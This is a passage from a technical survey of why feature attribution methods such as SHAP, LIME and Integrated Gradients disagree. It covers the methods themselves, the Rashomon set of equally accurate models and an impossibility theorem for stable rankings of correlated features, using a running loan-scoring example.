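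Two methods that share a baseline can still disagree because they change the features from baseline to input in different ways. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, while the Shapley method switches them one at a time. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions to x₁ and x₂ of 180 and 36 for Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 for Shapley values. Both pairs add up to 216, and both rank x₁ first.

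The ranking can change too, as it does when one explains the lender's approval instead of the score. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1.4 or more. Income alone gives 1 and savings alone give 0.5, so the applicant needed both. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) therefore give each feature ½, although income ranked first for the score. Integrated Gradients needs a smooth output, so suppose the probability of approval rises very steeply from 0 to 1 around a score of 1.4. On the straight path, the score reaches 1.4 only after income has passed its ceiling, when only savings can still raise it. Integrated Gradients therefore gives savings almost all the credit.

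Sarpong and Commey group such differences into five choices: what a missing feature means, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit backwards through a network's layers. The last choice matters for methods such as DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference activation, but not for the six methods here. The list is useful because two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may share few of these choices, and methods with different names can share most of them.

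Some of the choices should depend on who will read the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a lender explains a refusal, the baseline should have the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This is reasonable for advising the applicant but would be a poor choice for checking whether the lender discriminates by age, because age would get no attribution even if the model used it.

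### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace many of the differences to a single source. They show that eight methods, including all six described earlier, do the same kind of thing. Each replaces the model f near an input x with a simple linear function g, chosen to minimise an average error:

g* = arg min E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

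Here ξ is a random alteration of the input whose distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how poorly g matches f on the altered input, and the coefficients of g* are the attributions. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. In the table, KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model.

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
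| Gradient | the input plus vanishingly small normal noise | the model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus normal noise | the model's slopes |
| Gradient times Input | the input multiplied by a factor just below 1 | the model's slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | the input multiplied by a factor anywhere from 0 to 1 | the model's slopes |
| LIME | copies with some features set to 0, weighted by similarity to the input | the model's outputs |
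| KernelSHAP | copies with some features set to 0, with Shapley weights | the model's outputs |

In the lender's case, the gradient corresponds to the linear function 1 + 0.5 × x₂, which matches the score exactly for everyone with an income of at least 1 but gives 1 for a person with no income or savings, whose true score is 0. The linear function for Integrated Gradients gives the right score at both ends of the path, but halfway along it gives 0.75, when the true score is 1.25. Neither function fits everywhere, because the score has a bend.

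Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any function of the simple kind can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst-case loss is at least D. If the model is linear, D is 0 and the theorem sets no limit on how well an explanation can fit. D grows as the model becomes less linear. The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may contain inputs that no lender will ever see.

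The account also predicts which methods should agree. Methods that add noise to the input produce slopes, while methods that scale the input or switch features off produce something closer to the slope times the feature's value. Han and colleagues found these two groups when explaining neural networks trained on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, and so did LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input.

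They then tested the explanations by altering the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is right. The second group did best when the features were set to 0, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when normal noise was added instead. Each group did best on the test that used its own kind of alteration, so this kind of test can't show which method is better in general.

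The account leaves out the choice of baseline, because every entry in the table that scales the input or switches features off does so towards 0. The lender's example shows that changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the method stays the same. Readers therefore also need Sarpong and Commey's list, which includes the baseline, or reference input, as a separate item.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

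Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to predict what would happen if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including these two. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

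Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower the score. Someone looks at the attributions and decides by any rule at all. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where the score rises, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where it falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

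Flipping a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The same holds for any two behaviours one might want to tell apart, such as "income matters here" and "income makes no difference here".

The theorem requires the baseline to put some weight outside the range of values that the applicant is asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to contain models that follow either behaviour within that range and continue as simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

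The idea of the proof is easy to see with one feature. Take a baseline income of 0 and an actual income of 2. Completeness forces the attribution to equal h(2) − h(0), where h is the part of the score that depends on income. Here are three possible versions of h:

| Income's part of the score | h(0) | h(2) | Attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | raises the score |
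| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | lowers the score |

The attribution depends on the two ends, but the applicant is asking about the slope at one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can build a model that has both any given attribution and any given local behaviour.

The theorem doesn't compare attribution methods with each other, and it doesn't cover all of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the changes in question are small enough. For larger changes the gradient can fail too, as it does for the lender's score if the applicant's income might drop below 1. Later papers sometimes misdescribe the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and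 that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often people would be misled in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of very simple models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, under a condition on the baseline. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

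*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that one can deduce nothing definite about a complex model from a single local explanation unless the model's developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This is a stronger claim than Bilodeau and colleagues make, since their result leaves the gradient some use, but the practical point is similar. An attribution of 1 for income is informative about the applicant's prospects only together with some knowledge of the model's shape.

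### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues ran the six methods on four datasets. COMPAS has 4,937 defendants with seven features each, and German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants with twenty. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each of these two datasets. They used one neural network each for AG News, which has 127,600 sentences from news articles, and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the sample until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended. Most of the disagreement they found should therefore come from the methods and not from chance.

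For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. In those cases, features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The ten pairs may not have disagreed on average, since "multiple" could be a small share of the defendants. The more informative result is that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while pairs that crossed these two groups disagreed strongly. This held for every measure and list length tested, and Han and colleagues' account predicts this division.

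Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, partly because the rank agreement expected by chance is lower (1/20 versus 1/7). Krishna and colleagues also found that the methods disagreed as much or more on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may err in a different way. The lender's score illustrates a simpler possible reason. The more a model curves, the more its slope at a point, its average slope along a path and its fit over a wide neighbourhood will differ, even if every method computes its own quantity perfectly.

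On news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Eleven words are about a quarter of an average sentence, so unrelated rankings would score around 0.02. The methods agreed more than chance would predict, but two lists would still have different words at almost every position. Rank correlation over all the words showed less disagreement, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with each other. The gradient and Gradient times Input, which disagreed strongly on COMPAS, shared 61% of their top words. The division of the methods into two groups therefore depends partly on the kind of data.

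The image results look the most dramatic, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. But LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a modest number of image regions, while the gradient-based methods ranked individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP also both switch regions off and differ mainly in how they weight the results, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad come from different groups of methods. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. That may be true, but they compared no pair of methods on both regions and pixels, so these figures can't separate the effect of the division from the effect of the methods.

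### Disagreement between runs of one method

A single method can give conflicting explanations of the same model. When Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on fixed models, the top three features often changed. For a neural network trained on the credit dataset of 45,000 cases, even the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, German Credit and a set of diabetes records, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs, so the amount of instability varies greatly with the data.

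Looking only at confident predictions did not help much either. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but the opposite was true for several types of model on the large credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues think the attributions for these predictions may be small and close together, so that slight changes reorder them.

Much of this variation comes from the baseline, since each run drew a new sample of background data. If the analyst wants attributions relative to the whole training set, each sample gives an estimate, and the differences between estimates are error. But each sample is also a slightly different baseline with its own exact Shapley values. Some of the variation may also come from SHAP's sampling of feature combinations, which the researchers could not fully control.

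A popular way to make explanations more stable is to summarise the background data by a few cluster centres, found with the k-means algorithm, instead of drawing rows at random. The explanations then hardly change between runs, but they are relative to a different baseline, so they can differ from explanations that use the full background data. Hwang and colleagues compared the two. On the large credit dataset, the difference in the top three features exceeded the reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, it did so in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples.

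Repeated runs are also slow. Explaining 9,000 cases with one combination of settings took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. A lender that explains every decision therefore has an incentive to run SHAP only once, which doesn't show how much the ranking changes between runs.

### Do answers to different questions conflict?

Arguably, most of these conflicts are only apparent. "Slightly more income would not raise the score" and "income accounts for most of the gap between this applicant and someone with nothing" are both true of the lender's applicant. Sarpong and Commey call this disagreement without error. Attributions with opposite signs can also be compatible. Savings of 1 get an attribution of +0.5 against a baseline of 0 and −0.5 against a baseline of 2, because the applicant has more savings than one reference person and less than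 the other. The data scientist who saw a past bankruptcy count both for and against a loan denial may have been looking at two correct explanations.

The questions that explanation methods answer can differ in more than their baselines. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough to fix a prediction, and treats them as equally valid standards for a correct explanation. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. With a baseline of low income and low savings, Shapley values give each feature half the credit. The minimal sufficient subsets are income alone and savings alone. These results describe the same rule in different ways and don't contradict each other.

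People who use explanations rarely receive them as answers to different questions, and instead get two bar charts of "feature importance". One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed accepted that different methods produce different values but still wanted them to give "consistent insights" about which features matter most. Krishna and colleagues later showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, with a short description of each method. In 86% of the responses about how to resolve a disagreement, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Bove and colleagues add that someone with an interest in the outcome can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look justified.

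The study is weaker evidence than it first appears, because participants had to choose an explanation to rely on without being given a task to use it for. For someone who accepts the objection, "it depends" is the right answer. Still, a data scientist at work may be no better off, since users of explanation software don't usually have to specify what they want to know before it draws a chart.

The objection and the reply are compatible. Often the methods don't contradict each other, but the conclusions people draw from them do. If a loan officer reads "income ranks first" as advice to earn more, the advice is wrong for this applicant, even if the software computed the Shapley values correctly. The objection also doesn't cover every conflict. If two runs of SHAP are meant to estimate the same attributions relative to the same training data but rank different features first, at least one of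 them is wrong.

A lender can often avoid the problem by testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this for questions about what would happen if a feature changed, and they give a guarantee for one such case. If the output never changes faster than the input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. Most questions need far fewer runs. Two are enough for the applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1. Raising only income to 2.5 leaves the score at 1.5, while raising only savings to 1.5 increases it to 1.75.

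## Why models of similar accuracy receive different explanations

A lender could usually have deployed a different model that predicts repayment about as well. If the lender retrains the model, or replaces a neural network with a set of decision trees, the same explanation method may rank a different feature first even though accuracy barely changes.

### The Rashomon set

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. The simplest example is choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations as an illustration. Together they use 14 variables, and only one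 variable appears in more than one equation.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the set of good models a formal definition:

R(ε, f_ref, F) = {f ∈ F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

F is a class of models, such as all linear models whose weights stay below some limit. E[L(f)] is the expected error of model f on new cases, f_ref is a reference model, and ε is the tolerance. The analyst chooses the class, the reference model and the tolerance, and each choice can change which models count as good.

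Here the tolerance is an amount added to the reference model's error. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) and Li and colleagues instead use a percentage of that error. If the reference model is wrong 10% of the time, a relative tolerance of 5% includes models with an error of up to 10.5%, while a tolerance of five percentage points includes models with an error of up to 15%. Two papers that both mention "5%" may study sets of very different sizes.

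Finding every model in the set is hard even for simple types of model. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth 4. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that usually finds almost all the good trees. It quickly estimates how good a tree could become after each possible split and drops the splits whose estimates are too poor. For neural networks, researchers generally train a sample of models, so they see only the differences their training runs produce.

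### The range of importance among good models

To describe the whole set, Fisher and colleagues first measure how much one model relies on a feature. They scramble the feature, giving each case a value taken from some other case, and see how much the error grows:

MR(f) = (error with the feature scrambled) / (error with the original data)

A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a model reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, every good model relies on it heavily. If the range is wide, the data don't determine how much a good model relies on the feature, and a single model's explanation gives only one of the possible values.

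Suppose the lender's records contain each applicant's income twice, once as the applicant reported it (x₁) and once from the tax office (x₂), and the two figures are the same for every past borrower. Both are in standard deviations from the average. Consider the models

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

Since x₁ = x₂ for each past borrower, all these models make the same prediction for that borrower. But for an applicant one standard deviation above average, the common version of SHAP assigns *a* to reported income and 1 − *a* to tax-office income. Reported income ranks first if *a* is above 0.5, and tax-office income if it is below. The table also gives the model reliance, calculated using squared error and assuming that the outcome equals income plus random noise with a variance of 1.

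| a | SHAP, reported | SHAP, tax office | Reliance, reported | Reliance, tax office | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | tax office |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.72 | tax office |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.72 | 1.32 | reported |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | reported |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 9 | 3 | reported |

The last row shows that even the sign of an attribution can change while the predictions stay the same. If the class allows only values of a from 0 to 1, model class reliance runs from 1 to 3 for both features. The lower end of 1 means that the lender can do without either one of the copies of income. It still needs the other, because scrambling both together triples the error for every value of a.

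Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that have the same values for the other features. It gives 1 for both copies in every model, because neither copy adds information beyond the other. The conditional version of Shapley values also removes the disagreement, since it gives each copy half the credit whatever the value of a.

But the models respond differently if a new applicant overstates income by one standard deviation. The score rises by 0.9 when a = 0.9 and by 0.1 when a = 0.1. A lender worried about fraud needs to know which model it has, and the conditional versions would hide this. Features that are merely correlated cause a similar problem, and an impossibility theorem about stable rankings starts from that problem.

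### What decides which good model one gets

In the income example, the value of a depends on how the model is trained. Suppose the lender uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Because the two features are identical, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones, so which feature ranks first depends only on the random seed.

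Hyperparameters, the settings that the analyst chooses before training, can also determine a. A common one is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Even a small penalty leads to a = 0.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights has no such effect, since that sum is 1 for every a from 0 to 1. The type of model matters too. A decision tree with a single split can use only one of the two features, so the feature it uses gets all the credit.

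When features differ slightly, chance patterns in the training sample can make one of them look more useful. This can't happen when the features are exactly identical. Breiman found that removing a random 2% to 3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, changing only the starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

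*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of three random elements of neural network training: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The researchers trained 100 networks at a time, varying one element and fixing the other two, or varying all three. They did this for three tabular and two image datasets and four batch sizes (the number of cases per training step). They selected the networks whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best, and compared attributions for cases where two networks predicted the same class.

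On the tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features. Varying all three elements together gave similar results, which suggests that the starting weights were the main cause. Changing only the data order or the dropout left the explanations more alike. The income example gives some idea why, since there the order of the data can't change the gap between the weights. On images, the effects of the three elements differed less. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to the images themselves or to the different kind of network used for them.

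A larger Rashomon set didn't mean more disagreement. On the tabular datasets, changing the starting weights spread the networks' accuracy more widely, so fewer of them came close to the best one, but those few differed more in their explanations. The number of good models is therefore a poor predictor of how much their explanations will vary. All the networks in the data-order and dropout groups began from the same starting weights, which is a weakness of the design because another set might have given somewhat different results.

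### Tree models and linear models

Thackshanaramana studied how the type of model affects explanations by training 360 models, using 24 datasets, three random seeds and five types of model. Four types were tree-based (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and the fifth was logistic regression. The study compared the models' SHAP values on the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, which were 68.3% of test cases on average. Ten pairs of models on 9,351 cases gave 93,510 comparisons.

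| | All pairs | Two tree models | Tree and linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 93,510 | 56,106 | 37,404 |
| Mean rank correlation | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Rank correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% | about 22% | 55.6% |
| Some difference in the top three features | 76.8% | about 70% | 87.6% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other two columns and do not appear in the paper. Tree models agreed with each other more than with the logistic regression on nearly every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24. But in most comparisons, two tree models still differed somewhere in their top three features. Only 8.0% of all pairs shared no top-three feature, so partial differences were much more common than complete ones.

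One reason for these differences is that a linear model can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the true score is 3 × income + 2 × education × experience, and the three features are independent with an average of 0. The best linear model is 3 × income. For an applicant with values of 1, 2 and 2, the full model gives 3 + 8 = 11, and SHAP divides the 8 equally between education and experience, so each gets 4 and income gets 3. The linear model gives 3, all from income. If the lender approves every applicant who scores above 0, both models approve this one, but income is the most important feature in the linear model and the least important in the full model.

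The study also compared explanations on Adult, a dataset of personal incomes that is not among the 24. For 200 people who got the same prediction from XGBoost and the logistic regression, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. "Relationship" in this dataset has values such as husband and wife, which reveal a person's sex, so XGBoost could rely heavily on sex without sex appearing in its top three. An auditor looking for sex discrimination in these lists would flag the logistic regression and might wrongly pass XGBoost.

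### Same label, different score

Thackshanaramana concludes that models with identical predictive behaviour can have different explanations, and that the type of model is the cause. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it matched the models only on labels, and only for selected cases, while SHAP explains a continuous score. In the example with education and experience, both models approve the applicant, but one score is 11 and the other is 3, so it isn't surprising that the explanations differ. Exact SHAP values depend only on the model's scores and the background data, which Thackshanaramana uses in a proof, so two models that gave the same score to every possible input would have the same SHAP values.

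Some of the gap may also come from the explanation method. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. According to the paper, TreeSHAP uses the conditional version of Shapley values, while KernelSHAP usually uses a baseline version, so the two can explain even the same model differently. Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which works the same way for both types of model. The trees' explanations still agreed more with each other than with the logistic regression's, but the gap in rank correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main experiment. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but part of the original gap could equally have come from using two kinds of SHAP.

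The paper's main evidence against random training differences is that two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which consider every row and feature at each step, so changing the seed has no effect and the test probably compared a model with itself. The paper's results for neural networks show that training differences can matter a great deal, since 34.4% of comparisons between two networks had a rank correlation below 0.5.

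The five models may also not have been equally good. The logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.2% and XGBoost had 82.7%, so the logistic regression's error was about a fifth higher. On these averages, it would not count as equally good under the relative tolerance of 5% that Li and colleagues use.

Explanations can disagree even when models' scores nearly match. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. The networks' top features still varied widely in most of the comparisons, although gradient-based attributions stayed fairly close in size on the simpler tabular datasets. As in the income example, two models can give identical scores on all the available data and differ only on inputs that the data don't contain. Many explanation methods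 use such inputs, so they can explain the two models differently.

Thackshanaramana proposes a practical check that averages the rank correlation over all pairs of models for a given case. When this average was above 0.7 among four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The idea is sensible, but the result depends on which models are in the group. With four tree models and one linear model, six of the ten pairs compare two tree models, so a high average may mostly reflect how similar the tree models are.

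### What a faithful explanation can and cannot support

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* treats conflicting explanations from two good models as a reason to check whether the explanations are faithful. The check is worthwhile, but both explanations may be perfectly faithful. In the income example, one model really does give 60% of the weight to reported income and another gives it 40%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This is fine for an applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan, because the answer should describe the model that made the decision.

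Differing explanations become a problem when the lender replaces the model. In the earlier loan example, the applicant scores −0.80 under model 1 and −0.95 under model 2. Suppose the lender approves scores of −0.4 or more, refuses the applicant under model 1, and says that debt was the main reason. The applicant then reduces the debt by one standard deviation. Under model 1 the score rises to −0.30, which is enough for approval. But if the lender has switched to model 2 in the meantime, the score rises only to −0.65, and the lender refuses the applicant again even though the original explanation was correct.

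*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) warns that periodic retraining can make such inconsistencies worse, and proposes averaging the predictions of several models. It measures agreement by the angle between two lists of attributions, and finds that averaged models agree more closely. Averaging does less to make rankings agree. Suppose the lender averages 100 of the income models, with *a* drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each. The average *a* will nearly always be between 0.44 and 0.56, so two such averaged models will have very similar attributions, but which copy of income ranks first will still be a matter of chance.

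Treating one model's explanation as a fact about the world is the more serious mistake. A lender whose model has a = 1 might conclude that tax-office income is irrelevant to repayment and stop collecting it. The data don't support this conclusion, because a model with a = 0 fits them equally well. Müller and colleagues raise the same concern about scientists who use neural networks to form hypotheses about how their data arose. Training one network, or even a few, is unlikely to reveal all the patterns that predict equally well.

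Model class reliance can support such claims better because it shows whether a ranking holds across all the good models, which is much better evidence than one model's ranking. Fisher and colleagues used it to study the COMPAS risk score, whose formula is secret, by fitting models that predict the score from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on the second group, although the 95% confidence intervals around the two ranges do overlap slightly.

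The conclusion about COMPAS itself also requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues tested how much this kind of assumption matters by fitting linear models to simulated data with a curved relationship. The intervals based on model class reliance were reliable under moderate curvature but missed the true value too often under strong curvature. More data generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

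Even a correct range describes only how useful a feature is for prediction. Fisher and colleagues note that prior offences can help predict the score partly because arrest rates differ between racial groups. Low reliance on race therefore doesn't show that race has no influence on the score.

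## Why correlated features rule out a stable and complete ranking

When equally accurate models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a lender may want one ranking that fits all of them and still holds after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a short proof that no ranking can do this without leaving some features unranked. How much the result matters depends on how often good models conflict in this way and on what the lender gives up to avoid the conflict.

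### The theorem and its proof

Let φⱼ(f) be the global attribution of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and let j ≻ k mean that j ranks above k. Caraker and colleagues define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- A ranking is stable if it is one fixed order that applies to every model.
- A ranking is complete if, for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

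"Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, whereas in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem it meant that the attributions add up to a prediction. "Faithful" means only that the ranking follows the attributions, whether or not they describe the model correctly.

The theorem applies when, for any two features in a correlated group, some good model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. If it holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

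Of the earlier models with two copies of income, the one with a = 0.6 relies more on reported income, and the one with a = 0.4 relies more on tax-office income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

Under the definitions Caraker and colleagues use, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, so the definitions don't quite support their summary of the theorem as a choice of any two properties out of three. Faithfulness to the first model requires reported income to come first, and a tie is unfaithful to both models by the definition above. The summary does hold under a weaker definition, which the paper adopts later when it measures unfaithfulness. Under that definition, a ranking is unfaithful to a model only if it places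 features in an order that the model's attributions contradict. A tie places the features in no order, so a stable ranking with ties can be faithful to every model in this sense.

### When good models conflict

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property, so whether it applies in practice depends on whether that property holds.

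Symmetry is one sufficient condition for equally accurate models to rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose that exchanging the two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that the class of models is not built to favor either. Then exchanging their roles in any model that relies more on the first feature produces another model in the class, with the same expected error and the opposite order.

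This argument doesn't use correlation at all. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem, but two independent features with equal effects don't escape it. Correlation matters when the effects differ. Suppose the outcome is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, with β₁ > β₂ > 0, and both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. For a linear model to give the two features equal weight, its expected squared error has to rise by at least

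(β₁ − β₂)² × (1 − ρ) / 2

and a model that reverses their order needs slightly more. If the effects differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.02 for independent features and 0.0004 at a correlation of 0.98. With a noise variance of 1, that is 2% of the error in the first case and 0.04% in the second. A small tolerance therefore admits reversed models only if the features are highly correlated or have similar effects.

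Results on real data fit this pattern. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset, where two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98. Retraining reversed their order in the importance ranking about 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed only 2% of the time. In a consumer loan dataset, the order of age and length of credit history was stable despite a correlation of 0.86. Some of the instability in the breast cancer models came from varying the split between training and test data. Fixing the split reduced the share of feature pairs that counted as unstable from 37% to 23%.

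It is less clear how different two effects must be for their ranking to be stable. For simulated features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's tables shows reversals 48% of the time and another shows none.

### How far one feature dominates

Caraker and colleagues also calculate, for particular types of model, how much larger the dominant feature's attribution is than another feature's in the same group. These results need more assumptions than the theorem does.

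Boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the previous ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it removes the signal they share, and only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is still useful. Caraker and colleagues assume that attributions are proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, and that a tree captures all the signal in the feature it uses. The ratio of the two attributions is then

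φ_first / φ_other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Real trees behave quite differently, as the measured ratios of split counts show:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

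A corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²), fits the one-split trees better. Here α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures, and its best-fitting value is about 0.6. With that value the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, so the unlimited growth occurs only in the idealised case.

Better evidence supports the claim that boosting concentrates attribution on whichever feature the early trees use most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied only the number of trees. The top feature's share of its group's attribution grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the attributions. Adding trees to a boosted model is therefore a poor remedy for unstable rankings.

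Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. *The Attribution Impossibility* assumes that Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and sets the other weights to zero, so it gives Lasso's ratio as infinite for any ρ > 0. The assumption is too strong. If two features have equal effects and a correlation of 0.3, a Lasso with a small penalty keeps both, at nearly equal weights.

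A random forest trains its trees independently, so no feature accumulates an advantage. The ratio is 1 + O(1/√T) for T trees, so quadrupling the number of trees roughly halves the excess over 1. This bound rests on an informal argument that Caraker and colleagues did not check in Lean. Even if the bound is right, the theorem applies to forests, because with a ratio of 1.01 one feature still ranks first, and which one may depend on chance.

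### How common unstable rankings are

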